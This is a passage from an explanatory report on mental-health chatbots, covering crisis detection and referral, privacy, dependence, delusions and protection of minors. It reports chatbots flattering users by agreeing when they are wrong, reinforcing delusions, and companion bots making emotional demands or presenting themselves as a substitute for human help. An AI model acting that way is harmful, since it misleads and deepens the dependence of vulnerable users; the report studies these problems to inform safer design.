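Under the GDPR, children below a minimum age need a parent's authorisation for some uses of their data. This protects them from agreeing to things they do not understand and gives parents a say, but it may also deter teenagers who are afraid of a parent or ashamed of needing help. Most of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice were already keeping it to themselves. Liu and Liu would separate immediate safety support from permission to use data, so that a 14-year-old in danger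 would get a crisis number before anyone asked for a parent's approval. They leave parents' wider role to each country's law.

### Privacy and the search for danger

Software that looks for signs of suicide risk has to scan everyone's messages, including those of the many users who are in no danger. The argument for scanning is that nobody can respond to a risk they have not noticed, and a person may have told only the chatbot. Therapists also break confidentiality to prevent serious harm, so an exception for emergencies would not by itself make chatbots less private than therapy.

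The argument against reporting users is that people may say less if they expect a company to report them, which would cost the chatbot its chance to help. False alarms are also a problem. If one conversation in 500 involves real danger, and the software catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, then in 100,000 conversations it would find 180 people in danger and flag 998 others. If employees read every flagged conversation, about 85% of what they read would come from people who were not at risk.

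Therapists also work under professional rules on when to warn others, and it is unclear how those rules apply to a chatbot. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found articles discussing whether a chatbot should follow these rules when a user threatens someone, and whether anyone should trace the user. Companies appear to handle such threats inconsistently. The Korean-language newspaper article *AI한테만 말했는데”…챗봇과 은밀한 대화, 민·형사 재판 증거로 쓰인다* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026) contrasts a Canadian case that was not reported to police and ended in a mass shooting with a murder plan in Florida that did reach the police.

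Much of the conflict depends on what happens after the software flags a message. Changing the chatbot's next reply intrudes little further on privacy, because no person needs to see the message. Keeping a copy, letting an employee read it and telling the police are progressively more intrusive. The case for automatic support within the chat is strong. Reporting people to outsiders needs more justification, and users should be able to read the criteria for reporting before they confide anything.

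### Disclosing who governs the system

A full governance disclosure would contain:

- the company legally responsible, and the people in charge of clinical safety and data protection
- any regulator or auditor that approved the product, and the version and purpose the approval covers
- who can suspend the product, and on what grounds
- the underlying model, its supplier and a dated log of updates
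- the tests before release, who ran them and the results, including failures
- serious incidents and crisis referrals since release, and what the company changed afterwards
- how to complain, and what happens to users and their records if the product closes.

Closure can affect many users. Earkick and Youper, two mental health apps that together reported more than 3 million users, disappeared from one or both of the main app stores while Common Sense Media was preparing *AI Mental Health Apps*. Users received no notice or referral to other care.

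Wysa, a purpose-built mental health app, publishes a lot about how it handles data. Its Global Privacy Policy, last revised on 5 June 2026, covers AI, data sharing, complaints and breaches, and has a child-friendly version. The company also lists its service providers. According to its public change log, Wysa began further processing of children's and young people's data for population health in December 2025. In the same update, it renamed the "AI Coach" the "Conversation Space" to match its marketing, which makes it less obvious from the name that the user is talking to AI. The May 2026 log entry for a separate app, Wysa Assure, mentions a zero-retention setting with the LLM supplier, which should mean that the supplier does not keep the conversations. Wysa's *For California Residents* states that the company does not sell data but shares what is required with approved third parties.

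Wysa says it follows the clinical safety standard DCB0129 and aligns with the information security standard ISO 27001, according to MIT Solve's *AI Coach for Mental Resilience*. Outside organizations have checked some of its privacy practices. The Mozilla Foundation praised them in 2022, but noted that Consumer Reports had found Wysa sharing some data with Facebook the year before. Mozilla thought the data was probably not personal.

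Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose chatbot Claude, publishes system cards that report tests of its models. It also discloses in its privacy policy that it collects and uses both what people type and what Claude replies. The judge cited this policy as a reason why Heppner could not expect the conversations to be confidential.

These documents give more information about data and testing than about who has authority over a chatbot. A privacy policy is not designed to show who could halt a chatbot after a series of dangerous replies, and a log of changes to the policy's wording does not record failures. A presentation on the FDA's website calls for more openness about how people use general-purpose models for mental health. It cites a California law that requires chatbot operators to report statistics on the use of their suicide protocols. Those figures could show how often a company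 offered crisis help, but not whether the person accepted it or it came in time.

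## Detecting a crisis and passing the person to human help

Escalation is the process by which a chatbot directs a person at risk to a crisis line, a clinician or an emergency service. The software first has to recognise danger in what the person types, then choose a reply and offer a route to human help. Someone should then check whether the person took it.

### Recognising risk in a conversation

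People in crisis often don't use words that a keyword list would catch. Such a list would probably flag "This job is killing me," which is usually a complaint, but miss "everyone will be fine without me," which can be a serious warning. People also mention suicide when they write an essay or describe something that happened ten years ago, and some people hide what they mean.

LLMs seem to have the most trouble with cases of moderate risk. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models answered suicide-related questions appropriately when the risk was very high or very low, but their answers differed from experts' judgement at the levels in between.

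The rest of the conversation can make an ambiguous message clearer. "Everyone will be fine without me" means one thing from someone planning a holiday and another from someone who has described feeling hopeless for twenty messages. Many safety filters examine only the latest message. In July 2026 a team working mostly at Sword Health, a digital health company that sponsored the research, published a design that takes in the whole conversation. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe a safety layer that works alongside any LLM and has three parts:

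- A small classifier processes each new message together with everything before it, and labels it safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. The team tuned it to miss as few real cases as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
- A larger model, the "pass-gate", checks each flagged message against written clinical rules. It screens out figures of speech, academic questions and past events with no sign of present danger.
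- If the pass-gate confirms the risk, the layer adds instructions to the chatbot's prompt on how to reply.

To test the design, the team created 200 fictional patients from accounts of mental health problems in a collection of Reddit posts. An LLM played each patient in conversation with GPT-5-chat or the open-source model Qwen3.5-27B. Five licensed psychologists rated the 662 conversations without knowing whether the safety layer was on. A conversation counted as risky if any psychologist flagged any message in it.

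The layer recognised 92% of the risky conversations and correctly classified 85% of the safe ones as safe. All its false alarms on safe conversations concerned harm to others, which the psychologists also found harder to agree on. Accuracy did not fall measurably as conversations got longer, but only 47 of the 400 conversations in this analysis reached 19 turns, and the team excluded any that reached 50. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the layer would work for someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months.

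The layer did much worse on single messages, catching only 57% of those that at least one psychologist had flagged. It could still score well on whole conversations because one correct flag per conversation was enough. In a typical conversation it first flagged a risk at the same turn as the psychologists, but the average delay was 1.9 turns, so it was sometimes considerably later. When the psychologists disagreed with each other about where the risk began, they were about two turns apart on average.

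### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms, already a privacy problem, also limit how far a company can act on a detector's results. How common they are depends on how many users are really in danger. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in July 2025, so 0.15% would be just over a million people a week. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing the 0.15% figure in November 2026.

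Suppose a hypothetical product has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk. Its detector has 95% sensitivity, so it flags 95% of the people at risk, and 99% specificity, so it does not flag 99% of everyone else. The detector finds 1,425 people at risk and misses 75, but it also flags 9,985 of the 998,500 users who are not at risk. Only 12.5% of its 11,410 flags are correct.

| Illustrative detector | Correct flags | False flags | People missed | Share of flags that are right |
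|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,425 | 9,985 | 75 | 12.5% |
| 100% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,500 | 9,985 | 0 | 13.1% |
| 95% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 1,425 | About 999 | 75 | About 59% |
| First detector plus a second check | About 1,354 | About 999 | About 146 | About 58% |

Finding every person at risk hardly changes the share of correct flags, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger group who are not at risk. A second check can help. The last row shows the results if this check confirms 95% of the correct flags and only 10% of the false ones. The check would remove nearly 9,000 false alarms but also miss another 71 people in danger.

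The pass-gate applies the same idea, with mixed results. On one public set of single messages, it raised specificity from 90.0% to 98.4% but lowered sensitivity from 88.8% to 87.7%. On another set, it raised specificity only from 92.5% to 94.1%.

A company that advertises "99% specificity" for its crisis detector should state whether that figure applies to messages, conversations or people. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

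OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. A question within the chat intrudes far less than a report to outsiders, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for asking "Are you thinking about suicide?" and a much higher one for contacting anyone else.

Missed cases are harder to count because the system has no record of them. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations from users of the wellness app Ash who had agreed to share data for research. They reported the result with the "rule of three". If reviewers find no missed cases, the true rate is probably below three divided by the number of conversations reviewed, or 0.5% here.

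That limit would be too loose for a general-purpose chatbot. If 0.15% of its conversations involved a suicidal plan, a random sample of 600 would have about a 40% chance of containing none. A detector that missed every such conversation could then pass the review. Reviewers would need a far larger sample, or one that deliberately included more people likely to be at risk.

### Choosing the reply

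Once the system confirms a risk, it can send a reply that people prepared in advance or have the LLM write one under special instructions. Areias and colleagues instruct the chatbot to acknowledge what the person has disclosed, express concern without judgement, and give crisis contacts when danger is imminent. The chatbot should then continue the conversation. If the risk is unclear, it should ask before escalating.

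In the simulations, these instructions raised the estimated chance of a response the psychologists considered proper from 62.9% to 88.5% with GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% with Qwen. Most of the improvement came from fewer weak responses, such as mentioning a crisis line and then returning to ordinary conversation too soon. The estimates are imprecise (the plausible range for GPT-5-chat with the instructions is 68.6% to 96.7%), but both models clearly improved.

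Each pair of conversations was identical until the layer first confirmed a risk, so the comparison mainly measures how much the instructions help after the layer detects a risk. It can't show what happens to someone whose risk the layer misses. The simulated patients also had no real helpline to call.

A generated reply can still go wrong in ways that nobody predicted, so Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng (2026), in *Copewell*, tightly constrained the crisis replies in their wellness app. A supervising program monitors every conversation. When it detects signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, it overrides the app's other programs and sends a reply with set elements, including an acknowledgement of the person's feelings and crisis services for their country. The acknowledgement comes first because the mental health practitioners advising the team agreed that people should feel heard before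 a referral.

Clinicians can check a fixed reply beforehand, and it prevents the model from inventing a phone number. But the reply may not fit what the person has just said, and someone who receives the same words twice may feel dismissed.

Yenikent and colleagues tested the app's safety on 50 cases, 30 about crises and 20 about medical advice. It recognised all 30 crisis cases, but by the rule of three, a perfect score on 30 cases is compatible with missing up to 10% of similar ones. The team reports that every escalation was appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the app tended to treat frustrated exaggeration as a crisis. When users wrote again after a crisis reply, the app sometimes kept talking when it should have urged them more strongly to go to an emergency room.

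The company did this testing itself. Ten early users also gave feedback on the app in general. The team did not compare fixed replies with generated ones, so it has not yet shown that its main design choice makes people safer. One compromise would be to use fixed text where a mistake is most dangerous, such as in phone numbers and emergency advice, and let the model write the rest.

Experts do not always agree on what makes a good reply. Clinicians who scored ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This disagreement makes small differences between products hard to interpret, although some failures, such as ignoring a clear statement of intent, are easy to recognise.

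### When a referral feels like a rejection

Balcombe and colleagues' warning that abrupt redirection can feel like rejection draws on earlier interviews with users. For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who used generative chatbots for their mental health. Most said that safety measures had disrupted what otherwise felt like a refuge. Li, aged 18, said that after such a response "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Anna, 24, had already called a local crisis line and found it unhelpful, but the chatbot kept advising her to speak to a professional.

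Another participant began avoiding subjects that triggered warnings, which is a problem for detection as well as for comfort. If people learn which words end a supportive conversation, those in most danger may stop using them, and the software will have fewer signs of a crisis to detect.

Siddals and colleagues argue that scripted redirection restricts generative AI when people need it most, and that the AI can do more in a crisis than these scripts allow. Their interviews are good evidence that redirection can feel like rejection, but much weaker evidence that continuing to talk to the chatbot is safer. The participants were volunteers, mostly with milder conditions and good experiences of chatbots, and people whose conversations had ended badly were less likely to take part.

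People who had used AI during a crisis described similar frustration in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025). One was annoyed that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep without calling. 16% of respondents simply went to sleep after the conversation. The researchers considered this less desirable than a positive step such as seeking help, but also saw it as a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

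The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues helps explain why a referral can be unwelcome. They questioned 202 adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people. For someone with that reason, calling a friend means doing what they were trying to avoid. Preference for crisis escalation was also lower among people with more severe problems.

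People with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, a pattern called help negation, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot that stopped referring people who dislike referrals might therefore do least for those at greatest risk.

Ni and Yang propose a handover that keeps the conversation going. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis arises. When it detects a risk, it slows the conversation, acknowledges the user's feelings and explains in plain language that safety rules restrict what it can discuss. It makes clear that these limits come from its design and are not the user's fault. It then offers two to four choices, such as a calming exercise, drafting a message to someone they trust, or planning a call to a helpline. If the user hesitates to call, the chatbot asks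 what would make it easier. The user can come back later.

A chatbot that only repeats a hotline number would not learn why a student refuses to call a stranger. If asked, the student might explain that speaking aloud would wake a roommate. The chatbot could then suggest a text service or help the student write to a sister.

The ten-stage proposal is untested, and Ni and Yang call it a design hypothesis. Their evidence that abrupt refusals cause harm consists largely of a social media post and users' accounts from other research, including the interviews by Siddals and colleagues. The simulations by Areias and colleagues offer some indirect support. Their instructions also kept the conversation going, and psychologists' ratings of rapport improved with Qwen but did not clearly change with GPT-5-chat. However, a person in distress might have judged the same replies differently than the psychologists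 did.

Someone in immediate danger also needs emergency contacts in the first reply, not after several stages of reassurance. Ni and Yang's sample wording, such as "Let's take this step together," may comfort the user but also strengthen their attachment to the chatbot, when the purpose is to bring in another person.

### Finding a person to take over

The simplest referral is a telephone number, but the user must then leave the chat, make the call and explain everything again to a stranger. A company could make this easier by connecting the user directly to a trained responder and, with the user's permission, passing on a short summary of the conversation. That would require enough responders to answer at any hour.

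OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (7 May 2026) describes a less direct route to human help, an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in on the user, but includes no part of the chat.

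Human review should prevent many mistaken messages, and the limited notice protects some of the user's privacy. But the feature works only for people who set it up beforehand and have someone to nominate. Those who turned to AI because they feared being a burden may be especially reluctant to nominate anyone. The contact may also be asleep or be part of the reason for the crisis. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour, which may be too slow in an emergency.

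Human review also depends on keeping false alarms down. If the first illustrative detector scanned 700 million users a week, it would flag about 8 million. The small team OpenAI describes could not review that many cases, so it needs a much stricter threshold or far fewer users to cover.

Referral becomes harder still when a chatbot serves many countries. Crisis lines differ in their numbers, opening hours and languages, and a directory goes out of date unless someone maintains it. The chatbot also has to determine where the person is, and language is a poor guide to location. A Turkish speaker in Berlin, for example, may want a counsellor who speaks Turkish but need an ambulance in Germany. Copewell infers the country from the conversation, asks if it can't tell, and uses a global directory if the answer is still unclear.

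A correct helpline number may not be enough, because the line might not serve teenagers or might charge for calls. Where attempted suicide is a crime, contacting the authorities could put the person in further danger. The protocol from Areias and colleagues uses American services such as the 988 crisis line, so a company in another country would have to replace the contacts and check that the advice still suited local services. It would also need to test crisis detection in each language, because idioms for despair differ.

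These difficulties help explain why Caroline Figueroa called at the January 2026 workshop for agreed referral frameworks, which WHO reported as an urgent need. The organisers' account, from Mondai, does not include a draft framework. A useful framework would have to specify which service each level of risk requires, what information goes with the person, who remains responsible until somebody answers, and what to do where there is no suitable service.

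AI companies and mental health organisations have begun to meet to discuss how chatbots should handle conversations about suicide and self-injury. *When a Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes one such meeting, a two-day workshop at OpenAI's office whose participants included Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. But the International Association for Suicide Prevention told the 79th World Health Assembly that AI governance frameworks do not yet adequately reflect the evidence on suicide prevention.

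### After the offer

Many people decline a referral or never act on it. Nepal and colleagues point out that only a minority of people who see crisis line information when they search online about suicide call the line. They add that current frameworks and laws, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services, don't specify what a chatbot should do when someone refuses a referral.

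In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every offer of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot made a referral at first, but the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Persistence alone is a poor measure of care. After the user changed the subject, only 0.7% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's replies included a question about the user's safety. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but while the user was refusing help, nearly all of their replies included a question about safety. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about what was stopping the person from seeking it. Anna had already tried a crisis line, so that question would have been more useful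 to her than another recommendation to call one.

The chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. If a handover keeps the conversation going, the chatbot can end up replacing the human help it was supposed to introduce. Nepal and colleagues used a scripted user who gave no personal history and tested the models without the extra safety layers that consumer apps may add. They do not claim to know how often a chatbot should repeat a referral.

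If the user agrees to call a helpline, the chatbot usually can't tell whether they did. Someone who stops typing may be talking to a counsellor, asleep or in danger. A click on a helpline link shows interest but doesn't confirm that the user reached anyone, and a confidential helpline should not tell a technology company who has called. OpenAI does not describe a step in which a trusted contact reports back after being notified.

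The chatbot could ask permission to check in later, or raise the subject when the person returns. With users' consent, companies could also test different wordings of the referral, ask people a day later whether they had reached anyone, and keep the wording that most often led to human help.

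## Limiting dependence, false beliefs and harm to minors

Crisis safeguards respond to dangerous messages, but harms such as dependence or a strengthened delusion can develop over months without any such message. Researchers therefore propose changing ordinary conversations so that the chatbot disagrees when it has reason to, avoids claiming to have feelings, suggests breaks and remembers less about the user. They also propose monitoring how a person's use changes from session to session. There is little evidence yet that these measures work, partly because researchers know little about how often the harms occur and what causes them.

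In their August 2026 scoping review, Diel and colleagues found 119 articles on the mental health harms of LLM chatbots and sorted them into five groups.

| Subject | Articles | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | All conceptual |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of chatbots' replies to written scenarios |
| Overreliance on chatbots for thinking | 15 | 5 correlational studies, 4 interview studies, 3 experiments |
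| Dependence | 36 | 19 correlational studies at a single point in time, 1 experiment |
| "AI psychosis" | 7 | 6 conceptual articles, 1 test of chatbots' replies |

A test on written scenarios can show that a chatbot gives a bad reply, but not how the reply affects a person, who might ignore it. The best-supported harm is a decline in performance after people hand over a thinking task, such as writing an essay, which is quite different from emotional dependence. Diel and colleagues excluded articles about benefits, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

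### Sycophancy

Developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. A model can therefore learn to agree even when the user is wrong. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her friends are avoiding her and that she should stop contacting them. If the chatbot agrees, she loses a chance to find out whether she is mistaken. She may also mistake its agreement for an independent opinion, when it has only repeated her own view.

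A warning label is unlikely to be enough, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that explicit warnings about sycophancy did not reliably reduce its influence. The maker has to change the chatbot's replies. Balcombe and colleagues propose the "friction" described earlier, in which the chatbot slows the exchange and invites the user to reflect.

Rules for when a chatbot should disagree are hard to specify because the chatbot has only the user's account. The woman's friends may in fact be avoiding her. A sensible reply would ask what happened, offer another explanation and suggest that she contact one of them directly. A chatbot that routinely disagreed could do harm too, for instance by doubting someone who describes a partner's violence.

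Diel and colleagues found no research on whether sycophancy changes users' symptoms. Developers still have good reason to reduce it, because a chatbot that endorses a false statement gives wrong information whether or not anyone's health suffers.

### Simulated bonds and emotional dependence

In the usual account of emotional dependence, a lonely or distressed person turns to a chatbot for relief, comes to see it as someone who understands, and then uses it to escape from problems with other people. Time with the chatbot replaces time with friends, which leaves the person lonelier. The chatbot can increase this dependence by simulating a relationship with obligations on both sides. One analysis of online posts about Replika found that the chatbot expressed intense needs and demands of its own.

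Users can become strongly attached to AI companions. Researchers interviewed 58 users of the companion app Soulmate after it shut down, and many compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

Most studies of dependence link it to loneliness, anxiety and depression, but distress may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. In a study that assessed 3,843 adolescents twice, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. However, a meta-analysis of 21 papers found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other. The association probably exists at least partly because unhappy people seek out chatbots.

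Estimates of how many people are dependent are also unreliable. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76% scored in the range for light to moderate dependence on the researchers' own questionnaire. Many such questionnaires adapt items from scales for smartphone or social media addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinical assessments. Some mix emotional attachment with practical reliance, so a programmer who can't work comfortably without a chatbot might score as dependent. Diel and colleagues warn against treating every bond with a chatbot as an illness, since some users experience these bonds as positive.

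The only experiment they found on dependence came from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. According to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers registered their questions about voice and topic in advance and paid each participant $100.

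People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' answers at the start. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and on problematic use, meaning use that is excessive or compulsive. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone who had a bad month might have talked more because of it. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not rule that out.

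The trial also cannot show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely, because every participant used it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The random assignment does allow a fair test of voice and topic, but the results are weak. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though the advantage faded with longer daily use. These comparisons adjust for time spent, which can distort the results because the assigned voice affected that time. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Diel and colleagues summarise the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

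The expressive voice did not lead to more dependence, even though it should have made a simulated bond easier to form. This is some evidence against the idea that a colder chatbot would protect people, although about five minutes a day is little exposure. Most of the participants had never used a companion chatbot, and their average age was 40, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects on a lonely teenager whose companion has claimed to miss them every night for a year.

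Several frameworks would forbid such claims of feeling. Fang and colleagues did not test that rule, but there is a case for it even if it does not prevent loneliness. A person may stay in a conversation, or keep paying for a subscription, to avoid hurting the product's feelings, even though its maker has no good grounds for saying that it has feelings.

### Design for engagement

A company that sells subscriptions or advertising usually earns more when people come back. Balcombe and colleagues state that some commercial systems, especially companions, are optimised for engagement, retention and immediate satisfaction. Fang and colleagues cite a figure that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT and similar products. Part of the difference may be that a chat with a companion has no task to finish. Diel and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that unpredictable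 replies and visual characters make these products habit-forming, because an uncertain reward encourages people to try again.

The simplest safeguard is a reminder to take a break. A June 2025 health advisory for young people recommended similar measures, including periodic notices that the user is talking to a bot and encouragement to seek out real people, according to *A new health advisory calls on AI developers to protect young people* (Chatterjee, 2025). A company could go further by ending sessions after a set time, or by not sending messages that prompt the user to return.

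None of the dependence studies that Diel and colleagues reviewed tested break reminders in an experiment. Reminders may do nothing if people dismiss them, as they often do with frequent alerts. A convincing trial would randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without reminders and track their sleep and friendships as well as their minutes of use. A group with a different daily activity would also help, such as the word games that researchers compared with Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

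Time spent with a chatbot may be the wrong thing to limit. Fang and colleagues cite research on online games in which intensely involved players had better psychological and social outcomes than lonely players who played more casually. An hour spent rehearsing a job interview may help someone, while ten minutes could be harmful if they replace a phone call to a friend. Lost sleep, cancelled plans and postponed appointments are better warning signs, but a chatbot can usually learn about them only by asking the user.

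Balcombe and colleagues propose looking across sessions for signs such as growing dependence, resistance when the chatbot sets a limit, and delay in seeking human care. They have not yet validated these signs.

### Reinforced delusions

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for delusions that appear or get worse during heavy chatbot use. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite strong evidence against it. Balcombe and colleagues use the term "AI-mediated psychosis" and state that they do not mean AI biologically causes psychosis.

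The proposed process is a loop. For example, a man who suspects that his colleagues are hiding messages to him in meeting agendas might ask a chatbot to help decode them. The chatbot treats the task as a puzzle and finds a pattern, and he comes back more certain and with more agendas. His earlier messages and the chatbot's answers are now part of the conversation or its stored memory, so the next reply builds on them. Diel and colleagues cite researchers who call this bidirectional belief amplification. Long nights of chatting may also leave him with less sleep and less contact with other people, both of which can raise the risk of psychosis. He may eventually decide that the chatbot is sending him messages too, which would make it part of the delusion.

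The evidence for this account is thin. The single empirical article in the review tested several chatbots on simulated users who expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and more when the user hinted at a belief than when the user stated it outright. A filter for plainly bizarre statements would therefore miss some of the riskiest conversations. Because the users were simulated, the test does not show whether the same replies would worsen a real person's delusion.

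Real cases have come mainly from news reports and lawsuits. They justify investigation, but they can't show how common the problem is, and in any one case the illness may have begun before the heavy chatbot use. People in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often search the internet for explanations for their experiences, and many would now ask a chatbot. To tell whether chatbot use caused the illness, researchers would need medical histories from before that use began, as well as the chat records. Ideally, they would also compare these people with similar patients who rarely used chatbots.

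The chatbot could interrupt the loop as early as its next reply by acknowledging that the man is frightened without accepting his explanation, asking how he has been sleeping, and suggesting that he show the agendas to someone he trusts. Limiting its memory is another option. If the chatbot started afresh each day, yesterday's decoded messages would not shape today's answer unless he pasted them in again.

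A chatbot that remembered nothing would lose useful facts, such as a recent hospital stay or a decision to stop taking medication. Balcombe and colleagues recommend "bounded" memory, in which the chatbot keeps only some information. A maker might keep safety information that the user has agreed to store and discard the theories about coworkers, if its software could tell them apart. The design is plausible, but the team presents no trial of whether it slows the growth of a delusion.

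### Safeguards for minors

Frameworks ask for more protection for minors, partly because children are still learning how to make friends, settle arguments and manage their feelings. A chatbot that is always available and seldom objects could give them less practice at all three. Only one of the 32 general articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed made this developmental argument, and that article was conceptual. Children are also less able to judge a company's motives or consent to its use of their data. Adults may not notice a problem in time, because many young people who ask a chatbot for advice tell nobody.

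*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families. Nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion, and nearly three-quarters had by age 13. Most said they used chatbots for homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey by the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state. Roughly two to four pupils in each classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

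The widest international figures come from a Gallup survey with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, many of them adults. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to the use, the use led to loneliness, or something else explained both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which suggests that most companion users had friends.

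Researchers analyzed posts by teenagers who felt they relied too much on Character.AI chatbots and found reports of lost sleep, falling grades and relapse after attempts to stop. People who write such posts are not typical users, so the analysis can't show how many teenagers have these problems.

More structured products also show signs of benefit. Potel and Kumashiro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, describe a four-week study in which adolescents had eight scripted sessions on skills such as resolving conflicts, and generally found them useful and easy to use. In another study, high school students reported better social and academic well-being a week after using a scripted chatbot. Both studies were short, and neither tested an open-ended companion. The results suggest that a rule for minors should distinguish a bounded exercise from a simulated romantic partner.

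A company can treat minors differently only if it knows which users are minors, and Replika's maker had no way to check until Italy's regulator stepped in. Asking for a date of birth is easy but stops only children who give their real one. Checking identity documents is more reliable, but users must hand sensitive data to the company or its contractor, and some adults have no document. Software can also estimate age from a face or from the way someone writes. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and its software recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. The service would miss 10,000 minors and restrict 45,000 adults. It could let those adults prove their age, but it would then be collecting their documents.

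With parental controls, a parent identifies the child and chooses the settings. Linked accounts could let a parent set hours of use, turn off memory, block romantic role-play or receive an alert about a serious risk. These controls help when the parent knows about the chatbot and the child accepts them, but they do little if the child opens a second account or switches to another product. Prinstein said that children were using chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers", so alerts could deter some of them from asking for help at all. An alert could also make matters worse for a child whose distress concerns a parent.

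Both measures are easier to get right when protection depends less on them. If a company prevented its chatbot from claiming to love any user or pleading with them to stay, a 13-year-old it failed to identify as a minor would still have some protection.

In October 2026 a new group, the AI Psychological Research Coalition, held its first conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended, according to *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026). The coalition announced a shared agenda for research and policy in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). Its seven research areas include dependence, social relationships, and child and adolescent development, according to SmarterArticles, and the members plan a literature review that they will keep up to date.

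The coalition could help with the shortage of long-term studies, but the meeting set priorities and produced no new findings. An official of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the meeting, declared a "public health emergency". The coalition describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Campaigners can bring in families' experience and speed up a response, but the coalition's studies will be more persuasive if the people who design and check them have no stake in restriction.

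### Whether to restrict companion features

Supporters of restriction argue that companion chatbots can help people without their most worrying features. A chatbot can respond at three in the morning or teach a breathing exercise without claiming to be in love with the user or asking them to stay. The people most drawn to a simulated relationship may also be the least able to leave it, while the company profits from their attachment. Several bodies, including WHO's European office, consider the possible harm to children serious enough to act before there is proof. Some US states have begun to legislate on companion chatbots for similar reasons.

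One argument against these limits is that some users have few alternatives. In the Gallup survey, young people who had none of the kinds of friendship studied were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after the researchers accounted for the quality of their relationship with their parents. Advice to "talk to someone you trust" is little use to them. Users in earlier interviews described chatbots as a refuge, and the reaction to Soulmate's closure shows that taking a companion chatbot away can cause grief.

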